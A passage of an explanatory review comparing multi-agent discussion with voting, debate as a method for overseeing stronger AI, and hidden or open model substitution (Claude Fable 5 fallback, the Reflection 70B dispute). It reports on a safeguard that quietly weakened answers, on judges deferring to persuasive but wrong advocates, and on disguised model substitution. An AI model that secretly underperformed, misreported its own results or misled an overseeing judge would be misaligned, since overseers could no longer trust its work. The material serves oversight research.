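| A central model combines the answers | 2 | 65.51% | 60.94% |
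| | 3 | 66.09% | 60.53% |
| | 5 | 66.72% | 56.70% |

Voting alone raised Qwen's average by 4.9 points and Llama's by 10.4. Every form of discussion scored lower than the vote and required more computing. Only three of Qwen's nine debate averages beat the single model's, although Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently beats a single model.

With Qwen, discussion scored lower than voting overall only because of arithmetic. On that benchmark, a single copy scored 81%, the vote 99%, and two rounds of discussion among all five copies 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the same discussion 73.4%. Llama's vote stayed more than two points ahead of its best discussion even without arithmetic. These results don't establish that discussion generally does harm, but they give no reason to spend extra compute on it.

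Choi and colleagues found similar results with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On school mathematics, it scored 75.7% alone, 94.3% with a vote and at most 94.0% with discussion. They also gave copies of the 7B model different roles, such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. On the medical questions, these copies scored 84.2% with discussion and 82.4% with a vote. On school mathematics, the vote still scored higher, at 93.7% to 89.0%.

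### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on the Pólya urn, a classic probability problem. A model's belief might be represented by an urn containing 7 marbles marked with the right answer and 3 marked with a wrong one. The model answers by drawing a marble, so it is right 70% of the time. After each round, it adds a matching marble for every answer it has read.

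If five models start with identical urns, on average 3.5 of their answers are right. The updated urn then contains an average of 10.5 right marbles out of 15, which is again 70%. Five right answers would raise the model's belief in the right answer to 80%, and two would lower it to 60%, but over many discussions the changes cancel out. The belief is therefore a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

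The result depends on these assumptions:

- The models choose from a fixed set of answers, with probabilities that follow their current beliefs.
- A model gives every answer it reads the same weight, whatever argument comes with it.
- A model's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the models whose answers it reads. This holds, for example, when identical models all read one another.

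Choi and colleagues also prove a version for groups of different models, in which a measure of the group's belief stays constant on average.

The theorem concerns what each model believes, so it doesn't guarantee that the final vote will be as accurate as the initial one. If discussion makes all five models agree without changing their average accuracy of 70%, the final vote is right only 70% of the time, compared with 84% for the initial vote. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that models do tend to converge, with those in the minority usually adopting the majority's answer whether or not it is right.

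Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, followed groups of four models on five benchmarks. Over three rounds, the share of questions on which all four agreed rose from 66% to 92%, while the share on which at least one model had the right answer fell from 84.0% to 80.6%.

Choi and colleagues report that average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. Qwen's arithmetic scores fit the prediction less well. After three rounds, the group's vote scored 67%, compared with 81% for one copy alone, so discussion probably reduced accuracy there.

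Copies of one model may also have little new information to exchange. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had panels of three copies check whether documents supported a claim, and found that second-round arguments added few new ideas. On six benchmarks, the panels scored from 4.4 points lower to 8.5 points higher than a single model. But the single model was a different variant, so these differences don't isolate the effect of discussion.

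### When discussion can beat the vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove that discussion can beat the initial vote under different assumptions. In their theory, each model considers several interpretations of the task and uses the content of the other replies to decide among them. A reply counts as evidence for the interpretation under which it is most likely. The theorem requires that:

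- at least one initial reply fits the correct interpretation better than any other;
- the correct interpretation fits the question best and is the most likely to produce the right answer;
- no model rules out any interpretation completely;
- the replies are independent once the interpretation is fixed.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the last condition may fail if models copy one another or share strong biases. A particular discussion can still fail when one reply is good, because several replies that fit a wrong interpretation count as evidence for it.

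The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Choi and colleagues assume that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, while Hu and colleagues allow a reply's content to make the right answer more persuasive. Whether discussion helps therefore depends partly on whether right arguments persuade models more than wrong ones do.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether right and wrong arguments are equally persuasive, using two small models and 50 questions from each of two benchmarks. They took right and wrong arguments from earlier discussions, removed the answers and matched the arguments in length. With both models and on both benchmarks, a right argument raised the log-odds of the right answer by more than a wrong argument lowered them. This is direct evidence against equal persuasiveness, at least for these models.

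In a related test, three short messages endorsing the right answer raised accuracy from 31% to 66%. Accuracy was still about 31% when the messages withheld the answer, and 26% when they contained reasoning from another question, as a placebo. The models evidently needed to see the answer to improve. They might have followed a wrong answer just as readily, but this part of the experiment didn't test that.

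Zhao and colleagues also show how to calculate the gain over the initial vote exactly. It equals the number of questions where discussion corrects a wrong vote, minus the number where it overturns a correct one. The corrected questions include those where a minority of models had the right answer at first and those where no model did. In one test with 300 questions, the initial vote was wrong on 35 that at least one model had answered correctly. Discussion corrected 16 of these and 2 that no model had initially answered correctly, but it overturned 6 correct votes, for a net gain of 12 questions, or 4 percentage points.

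Choi and colleagues measured how much discussion could gain if models never abandoned a correct answer. They used the answer key to lock each model's answer as soon as it was right, and Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. As in the early work on self-correction, this measures what a perfect judge could add. They also tested two versions that didn't need the key. In one, models kept answers that matched the previous majority, and in the other, they sometimes switched to the majority answer. Both reached about 76.3% after two rounds, slightly below the 76.9% from voting alone.

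The methods that researchers proposed in 2026 depart from the assumptions of the martingale theorem in different ways.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to use one another's scores. This drops the assumption that all answers carry equal weight. They prove that the average belief in the right answer then rises if more confident answers are more often right. In the marble example, if each right answer added two marbles and each wrong one added one, the average belief would rise from 70% to about 75% in one round. If the models were more confident when wrong, the average belief would fall.

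**Diversity.** Zhu and colleagues also drew ten initial answers and started the discussion with the five that differed most. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91%. Only the starting point changes, so the martingale rule still applies to later rounds. Discarding repeated answers may also discard evidence that one of them is right, which leaves the discussion with more to do to identify the right answer.

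In Nguyen and colleagues' method, another model selects the replies that disagree most with each other and with the majority, and passes on only those. The replies a model reads are then no longer a representative sample of the group's beliefs, so the averaging assumption fails. Since the majority is often right, this should help only if the models can recognize a bad minority argument.

In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) have one model, the leader, answer first. It consults other models, one at a time, only if the probabilities of its answer's tokens suggest that it is unsure. Messages go only to the leader, so its belief need not match the average of those it consults, and the martingale theorem no longer applies. To prove that accuracy improves, Yoa and colleagues also have to assume that the other models supply a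 right answer often enough and that reading a right answer helps the leader.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a training method that also violates the assumption that models only count answers. The training adds each model's own critique of the discussion to its count of the answers. Belief in the right answer then rises on average if the critiques tend to favor the truth.

### Gains over a vote with the same budget

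The vote, like a solo baseline, should have the same computing budget as the discussion. That budget can go toward sampling more independent answers. Several of the published comparisons in the table don't match the budgets. The benchmarks also differ across studies, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

| Study and method | Model | Vote | With discussion | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, confidence and diversity | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 76.0% | About 30 answers compared with 5, plus training |
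| | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 70.8% | The same |
| Nguyen and colleagues, selective messages | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 55.9% | Discussion adds rounds and calls to the selecting model |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 64.0% | The same |
| | Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 74.4% | The same |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 71.1% | The same |
| Yoa and colleagues, five runs with a leader, then a vote | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.4% | 88.0% | Nearly equal: 5,400 tokens compared with 5,200 |
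| Zhao and colleagues, ordinary discussion | Qwen3-4B | 71.6% | 74.8% | Matched by number of calls |
| | OLMo-3-7B | 58.2% | 60.1% | The same |

Zhu and colleagues' result should also be compared with a vote among about 30 answers from the trained model. In a useful control, they trained the models to choose the best answer but not to report confidence. Starting from the same diverse answers, this version averaged 74.0% with Qwen and 70.0% with Llama, so the confidence scores added something beyond the training, though only a little for Llama.

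The comparison by Yoa and colleagues comes closest to using equal amounts of computing. Their gain of 1.6 points on MATH-500 is eight problems out of 500, which could be chance. The saving in tokens is clearer. A single run with a leader scored 87.2% with 1,100 tokens, about a fifth of what the vote among seven answers used. With GPT-4.1 mini, the single run scored 74.2% with 1,800 tokens, while the vote scored 73.8% with 7,300. Ordinary discussion among three copies of Gemini used 11,800 tokens and scored 74.8%, less than the 80.0% that one copy scored alone.

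Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary discussion among four copies with a vote among 20 answers. With Qwen3-4B, discussion beat the vote by 3.2 points, the largest gain in the table among comparisons with roughly matched budgets. Most of that gain comes from a single set of 60 moral questions, on which discussion scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven sets, discussion averaged 78.3% and the vote 77.5%. The result on the moral questions was also unstable, since discussion averaged 67.7% on them in five later runs, which didn't include the vote. With OLMo, discussion won on four sets and lost on four. Matching the number of calls also favors discussion somewhat, because each call after the first round processes the other models' replies as well as the question.

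Matching discussion and voting on tokens would be a stricter comparison. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports token counts for ordinary discussion with two larger models. Discussion beat a vote by 0.6 points with Llama 3.1 70B, using 4.1 times as many tokens, and by 0.9 points with Qwen2.5-32B, using 4.4 times as many. A vote among more answers might have produced part of these small gains.

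Liu and colleagues then combined the two models, which breaks the assumption that the participants are identical. The models discuss a question only if their first answers differ, and if they can't agree, more models join a weighted vote. This system scored 54.0% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while votes among copies of one model scored 47.0% with Llama and 41.9% with Qwen. The gain over those votes could have come from discussion or from using two different models. A better test would be to compare the system with a vote that mixed answers from both models and used the same number of tokens.

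## Debate before a judge: what the judge already knew

In multi-agent debate, the models that discuss a question also vote on it, but debate as a method of oversight leaves the decision to a separate judge. Two capable models argue for opposite answers, and the judge, a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers could use the verdicts to decide which answers to reward in training. The proposal relies on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side should usually win.

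For debate to work, the arguments have to let the judge reach correct verdicts it could not have reached alone. The judge may already have known the answers, so a high score after the debate doesn't establish this.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In the experiments that introduced this comparison, described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about a story the judge had not read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

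### Three sources of a right verdict

One debate in a recent experiment concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One side argued that the United States had banned them and so constrained an existing market, which is the right answer. The other argued that the government had only funded research and then given up. The first debater mentioned that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, entered commercial service in 1976. A judge could pick the right side for any of three reasons, and each calls for a different control:

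| Source of the verdict | In the example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own knowledge | The judge remembers Concorde | Ask the judge before the debate, or ask the same kind of judge without one |
| Evidence in the arguments | The judge learns about Concorde from the debater | Give the debaters a source text that the judge can't see |
| Deference to the speaker | The debater sounds like an expert | Assign an advocate the wrong answer and see whether the judge still agrees |

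The judge's accuracy before the debate is its solo baseline. Hiding the source text makes this baseline low, so any large improvement must come through the debaters. Hiding the text doesn't rule out deference, because a judge that can't see it may trust a debater who sounds confident.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts a lone consultant's answer 95% of the time, whether or not the answer is correct. If the consultant chooses its own side and is right on 90% of questions, the judge scores 86% even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, the same judge scores 50%.

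### Early experiments with hidden texts

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, and only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. A program checked the debaters' quotations and marked the genuine ones, and the judge was told to trust only those.

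Model judges scored 48% alone, about what guessing would give. They scored 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. Human judges scored 60%, 78% and 88% in the same three conditions. The judges could not have known most of the answers, so much of the gain must have come from what the debaters told them.

Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model preferred. Model judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Having an opponent therefore gave the judge some protection against deferring to a skilled speaker.

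A judge may need help because it lacks a document or because it lacks ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations, using nine tasks with 128 questions from each. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat the judge's unaided answers, but it did not beat giving the judge the article. On mathematics, logic and other tasks with nothing hidden, debate had little or no advantage over asking the judge directly.

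Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so they also let the consultant choose its side. Judges then found the consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, much like the deferential judge in the invented example. When one debater chose its side and another argued against it, judges were somewhat less likely to accept a right choice but much better at rejecting a wrong one.

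### People and models judging the same kind of debate

The supersonic example comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics, including quantum computers, black holes and 3D-printed organs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one for each statement, debated over three rounds with at most 100 words per turn and no hidden text.

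Across five experiments, 507 people acted as judges. They first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Carro and colleagues kept the numbers of judges with right and wrong beliefs roughly equal. The judges then chose between the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. In one experiment, the final question was about a different statement on the same topic, to test whether the judges had learned something more general.

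| What people received | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 before, 68 after |
| A debate, then a different question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 before, 57 after |
| A consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 before, 73 after |

Debate improved people's answers to the question under discussion. Nineteen people changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four changed the other way. With a consultant, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet confidence rose by 16 points. The gain on the different question was not statistically significant.

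The final accuracy of 57.6%, from 92 people choosing between two answers, isn't reliably better than guessing. People who began with a wrong belief about the general topic improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them were still wrong after the debate. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 62.5%, when Carro and colleagues afterwards put individual verdicts into groups of three and took the majority. When people discussed the debate with one another, their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

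Eight models also judged the debates without any instructions about what to believe. Half or more of their answers were right before they read anything, and usually far more than half. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published changes, where available:

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Share of wrong answers corrected | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
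| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | – | – |

After the debate, GPT-5.2 was 90% accurate and the average person 58%, but the gap had been even wider beforehand. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models' higher final accuracy probably reflects prior knowledge, since the facts were likely in their training data. Most of the credit for GPT-5.2's 90% therefore belongs to what it already knew, although someone who saw only the final scores would conclude that it was a much better judge.

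The paper's title is also too strong, given the models' high starting scores. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and three of the models corrected a larger share of their mistakes than people did. People gained more overall mainly because they had more mistakes to correct. Claude Sonnet 4 lost right answers at about the same rate as people, but this lowered its score more because it started with more of them. The shares of mistakes corrected are rough, since the five larger models each had only 14 to 30 wrong answers, and those may have been on the hardest questions.

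The three small models' losses have a different cause, the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's scores were 67.7% and 27.3%. Because order can also produce a right verdict, experimenters need to present each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did.

Carro and colleagues tried to remove the advantage of the judge models' prior knowledge by instructing them to hold either a right or a wrong belief about each topic. This lowered average accuracy before the debate to about 50%, and debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. But a model told to believe something false still has the fact in its weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.0% with right beliefs and 3.5% with wrong ones, which is very different from not knowing the answers. The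 instructions also told the judges to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that some changes may reflect how the models balanced these instructions rather than genuine changes of belief.

Under these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy after consultancy fell from 92% to 75% when it had started with correct beliefs and rose from 11% to 21% when it had started with wrong ones. We would expect both changes if Claude partly deferred to a lone consultant whatever its own starting belief, since the consultant was right half the time. After a debate, by contrast, its accuracy changed only slightly, rising from 91% to 93% when it had started with correct beliefs and falling from 13% to 8% when it had not.

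### Consultants who were right or wrong

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), measures more clearly how far people defer to a consultant. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical views. They assessed 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, with access to reference sources.

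In 448 debate sessions, people's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In 448 consultancy sessions, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Accuracy in consultancy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. These last figures combine results that Rahman and colleagues report separately for consultants who initially agreed and disagreed with the person. People were evidently not just deferring, because they agreed with right consultants more often than with wrong ones.

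The study's largest advantage for debate, 15.2 points among people with mainstream views, is the difference between their final scores of 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points and consultancy lowered it by 7.5, so about half of the advantage comes from the harm done by consultancy. Comparison with a plan for the wrong problem similarly made the real plans look better in the tests with LLaDA.

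Rahman and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, given the demographic details and beliefs of the human judges, scored 78.5% after debates in which the debaters knew these details. The human judges scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%. These scores all come from after the debates, so they don't show how many claims the model could have judged correctly without them. GPT-4o was also judging arguments from copies of itself, so this wasn't a test of a weaker model supervising a stronger one.

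### A critic whose claims the judge can check

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the assigned sides. A strong model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2 and argues for its solution. A critic, another copy of the strong model, decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The consultancy condition has no critic.

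They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 41%. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked through the problem themselves.

| Strong model and judge | Solved alone: strong model, judge | Gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge did its own check: consultancy, debate |
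|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (code) | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |

The critic helped three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs it helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic wrote.

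The debate itself contributed very little. In the successful pairs, removing every speech after the opening statements left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged, so one independent critique produced nearly all of the gain. In the programming test, a second consultant did not have the same effect.

The judge's contribution is less certain. In the successful pairs, its score was within three points of the critic's score at labeling the same solutions, so a script that copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. In oversight, the judge is supposed to catch a mistaken or dishonest critic, but the critics here chose their own side and weren't told to mislead. The frequent checks suggest that the judges weren't copying blindly. Assigning some critics the wrong verdict would show whether those checks protect against a bad critic.

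### What would reconcile the results

Hidden information explains much of the difference. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the debaters had a text that settled the question, and human and model judges both started near chance and gained 28 points. The people in the October experiment also lacked the relevant facts, but gained only 16 points and finished much lower. One likely reason is that they had no verified quotations. When two debaters disagreed about whether supersonic airliners existed, the judge could rely only on what they said. Models that already knew the facts had less to learn from the debate.

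The gap in ability between judge and debaters also matters, but there is more than one way to measure it. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, because the small models and Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too close to the debater in ability, both did worse after reading debates. Human judges don't fit this pattern neatly, since they probably knew much less than the debaters but still benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that the difference in solo scores didn't predict which of their programming pairs would benefit. It was 8.5 points in the pair that gained and 13.2 in one that didn't. They recommend comparing how well the critic and the judge recognize wrong answers, although five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

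How a judge can check an argument depends on the kind of question. If a critic claims that a program fails on a particular input, the judge can work through that input. To check a date or the result of an experiment, the judge needs to already know it or have a trusted source.

A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge and can't check the answers may do better if the stronger models settle the question between themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on expert-level questions on which two strong models at first disagreed. After a standard debate, weaker judges chose correctly 49.2% of the time. When the two models could change their answers and look for the source of their disagreement, the judges' accuracy rose to 62.1%.

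Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which both models agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the models agree on the right answer in 55% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 25%, and still disagree in the other 20%. A judge that guesses when they disagree is right in 65% of all cases, and a judge that always decides those disagreements correctly is right in only 75%. As Jiang and colleagues point out, accuracy then depends mainly on the two strong models. They also assume that those models are trying to find the truth, which an overseer would need to establish.

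## One model answering under another model's name: Claude Fable 5 and Reflection 70B

In debate, the judge still gives the verdict, even when other models did most of the reasoning. In other systems, a helper can replace the credited model and write the whole answer. Anthropic does this openly with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with a system that passes some requests to an older model. In September 2024, users accused the developers of Reflection 70B of doing something similar in secret. The developers denied it, and outsiders had no reliable way to check.

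### How Fable 5 hands over a request

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organizations. For the public version, Anthropic added *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check requests for misuse. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train competing models by extracting Claude's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 doesn't answer it, and Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious, so they also flag harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

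Anthropic's apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the app displays a notice, labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it, and stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The classifiers check everything Fable 5 reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

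In the developer interface, a flagged request produces a refusal by default. Developers who want an answer have to turn on fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes three records of who did what:

- The response names the model that wrote it, even if the developer asked for Fable 5.
- A marker in the reply shows where one model handed over to another.
- An itemized list shows every attempt, including the one that the classifier stopped.

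For about an hour after a switch, Anthropic's server may send requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. Those replies contain no marker, so a developer has to check the model name or the itemized list to see which model answered.

Two models can also write different parts of one reply. If a classifier stops Fable 5 after the user has seen the beginning of its answer, the fallback model continues from that text. If the developer asked to receive the whole reply at once, the server discards Fable 5's part and the fallback model starts over. The delivery setting can therefore determine which model deserves credit for the opening paragraph.

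In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn developers that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. They add that when several agents work together, a classifier that blocks one agent's request moves only that agent to the fallback model. So Opus 4.8 may have done part of a project that a developer has recorded as Fable 5's work.

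One safeguard was originally invisible. It was meant to make Fable 5 less effective, without notice, when people asked for help developing advanced language models. After what the programmer Simon Willison called a "huge outcry", Anthropic apologized and replaced this safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. The invisible version would have been worse for evaluators, because a deliberately weakened answer would have looked like the best Fable 5 could produce.

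### Two ways to score Fable 5

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Fable 5 ranked first on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, with a score of 64.9. About 8% of the tasks involved a fallback, but the rate varied widely by subject. Artificial Analysis separately reported rates of 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and 2% on GDPval-AA, a set of workplace tasks. On the programming benchmark ProgramBench, the rate was 100%, meaning Opus 4.8 took part in every task, according to a chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

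Evaluators can include Opus 4.8's answers, which measures what a user with fallback gets, or exclude them to measure Fable 5 by itself. There are two ways to exclude them. Counting each refusal as a failure measures what a developer without fallback gets. Leaving out the flagged tasks measures how well Fable 5 does on the tasks it is allowed to attempt.

The testing company Vals AI published one set of scores with fallback and another that counted refusals as failures. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second with fallback, scoring 93.18%, and 94th without it, scoring 55.56%. Opus 4.8 therefore answered about 38% of all the questions correctly, which accounts for roughly two fifths of the points listed under Fable 5's name.

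The 55.56% is also a poor measure of Fable 5's knowledge of science. The classifiers must have stopped it from answering at least 38% of the questions, so it answered at most 62% and got at least 89% of those right. On the Vals Index, the company's overall score, fallback made almost no difference (75.14% with it and 74.92% without), so readers who saw only that score would have missed how much fallback mattered in science.

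The evaluators at Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for agents, separated the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. It passed 22.8% of them, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall. (*Claude's Benchmark Problems* also says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. If every task counts equally, however, the three pass rates fit together only if Opus 4.8 took over about 15%.)

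Including the fallback answers can make Fable 5 look less capable than it is. On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered the 9% of questions that the classifiers flagged in its place, so nearly all of this lead must come from the other 91%, where it was probably closer to 8 points. Without classifiers, Fable 5 might well have scored higher than 53%.

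Claude Code records a switch between models in its log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes fallback an explicit setting. If the evaluator leaves it off, Inspect records the refusal and, where available, the kind of safeguard that caused it.

### What Fable 5.2 does now

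With the current version, Fable 5.2, most Claude applications still send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Developers using the API still have to set up fallback themselves.

Anthropic now says that it measured its published scores for Fable 5.2 with safeguards on unless it notes otherwise. For two cybersecurity benchmarks and one protein design benchmark, it instead gives the scores of Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version. It gives scores for both on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks for agents. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards seem to have made little difference there.

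Nobody has yet shown whether fallback has become less common in tests. When Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5.1 in September, fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens across its index. The 8% figure for Fable 5 is a share of tasks, and some tasks require far more text than others, so the two figures can't be compared.

### The dispute over Reflection 70B

Reflection 70B was supposed to be a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with extra training in noticing and correcting its own mistakes. Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced it in the first week of September 2024 as "the world's top open-source model". People could download its weights and test them. VentureBeat (2024) and The Decoder (2024) reported what happened next:

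1. On September 7, Artificial Analysis reported that the published weights scored no better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than the older Llama 3 70B, and well below Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer blamed a problem with the upload.
2. On September 8, Artificial Analysis reported on a version that it had tested through a private interface. The results were impressive but below the original claims, and Artificial Analysis couldn't verify which model it had tested.
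3. The developers uploaded new weights, but these did significantly worse than the private version. Users also presented evidence that the interface sometimes called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some replies said that the model was Claude, others left out the word "Claude" entirely, and the interface seemed to divide text into tokens differently from Llama.
4. On September 10, Shumer apologized for getting ahead of himself. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI ran the interface, wrote that "at no point was I running any models from other providers". He couldn't yet explain the odd behavior, and he couldn't reproduce the benchmark scores he had given Shumer.

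Nearly a month after the launch, Chaudhary published a longer explanation, along with model weights, training data and code. VentureBeat reports that he had found a bug in how the evaluation program handled replies from an external interface. The bug had inflated some scores, especially in mathematics. These are the scores from the launch and from his later tests:

| Benchmark | Announced | Revised |
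|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA (science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Chaudhary said he could reproduce some of the behavior that had made users suspicious, but again denied calling Claude or filtering out words.

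The tests showed that the first published weights did not perform as announced and that the private version did better. The developers also acknowledged that some of the announced scores were wrong. Users had circumstantial evidence that the interface sent prompts to Claude, but this remains an allegation, and the person who ran the servers denied it.

The weights published in October couldn't establish which model had been answering in September. One Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary had had time to train a new model that sometimes called itself Claude, but that isn't evidence that he did. Such replies could also have an innocent cause, because a model can learn to use another model's name from training data that the other model wrote. Another user found the phrase "as an AI language model" many times in Reflection's training data, which suggests that a chatbot had written some of it.

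### Why the model's own answer is weak evidence

When a model gives its name, it is usually repeating something from its training or its instructions. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, instructed three models from other developers to say they were Meta's LLaMA. Asking the models what they were then became a much less reliable way to identify them, although some replies contradicted the instruction.

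Even without misleading instructions, the models gave only their family and developer. Fewer than 5% of questions about details such as size produced a reliable answer, so this test can't detect a provider substituting a smaller model from the same family. A provider could also recognize questions about identity, send them to the real model and use a cheaper one for everything else.

### Tokenizers and statistical comparisons

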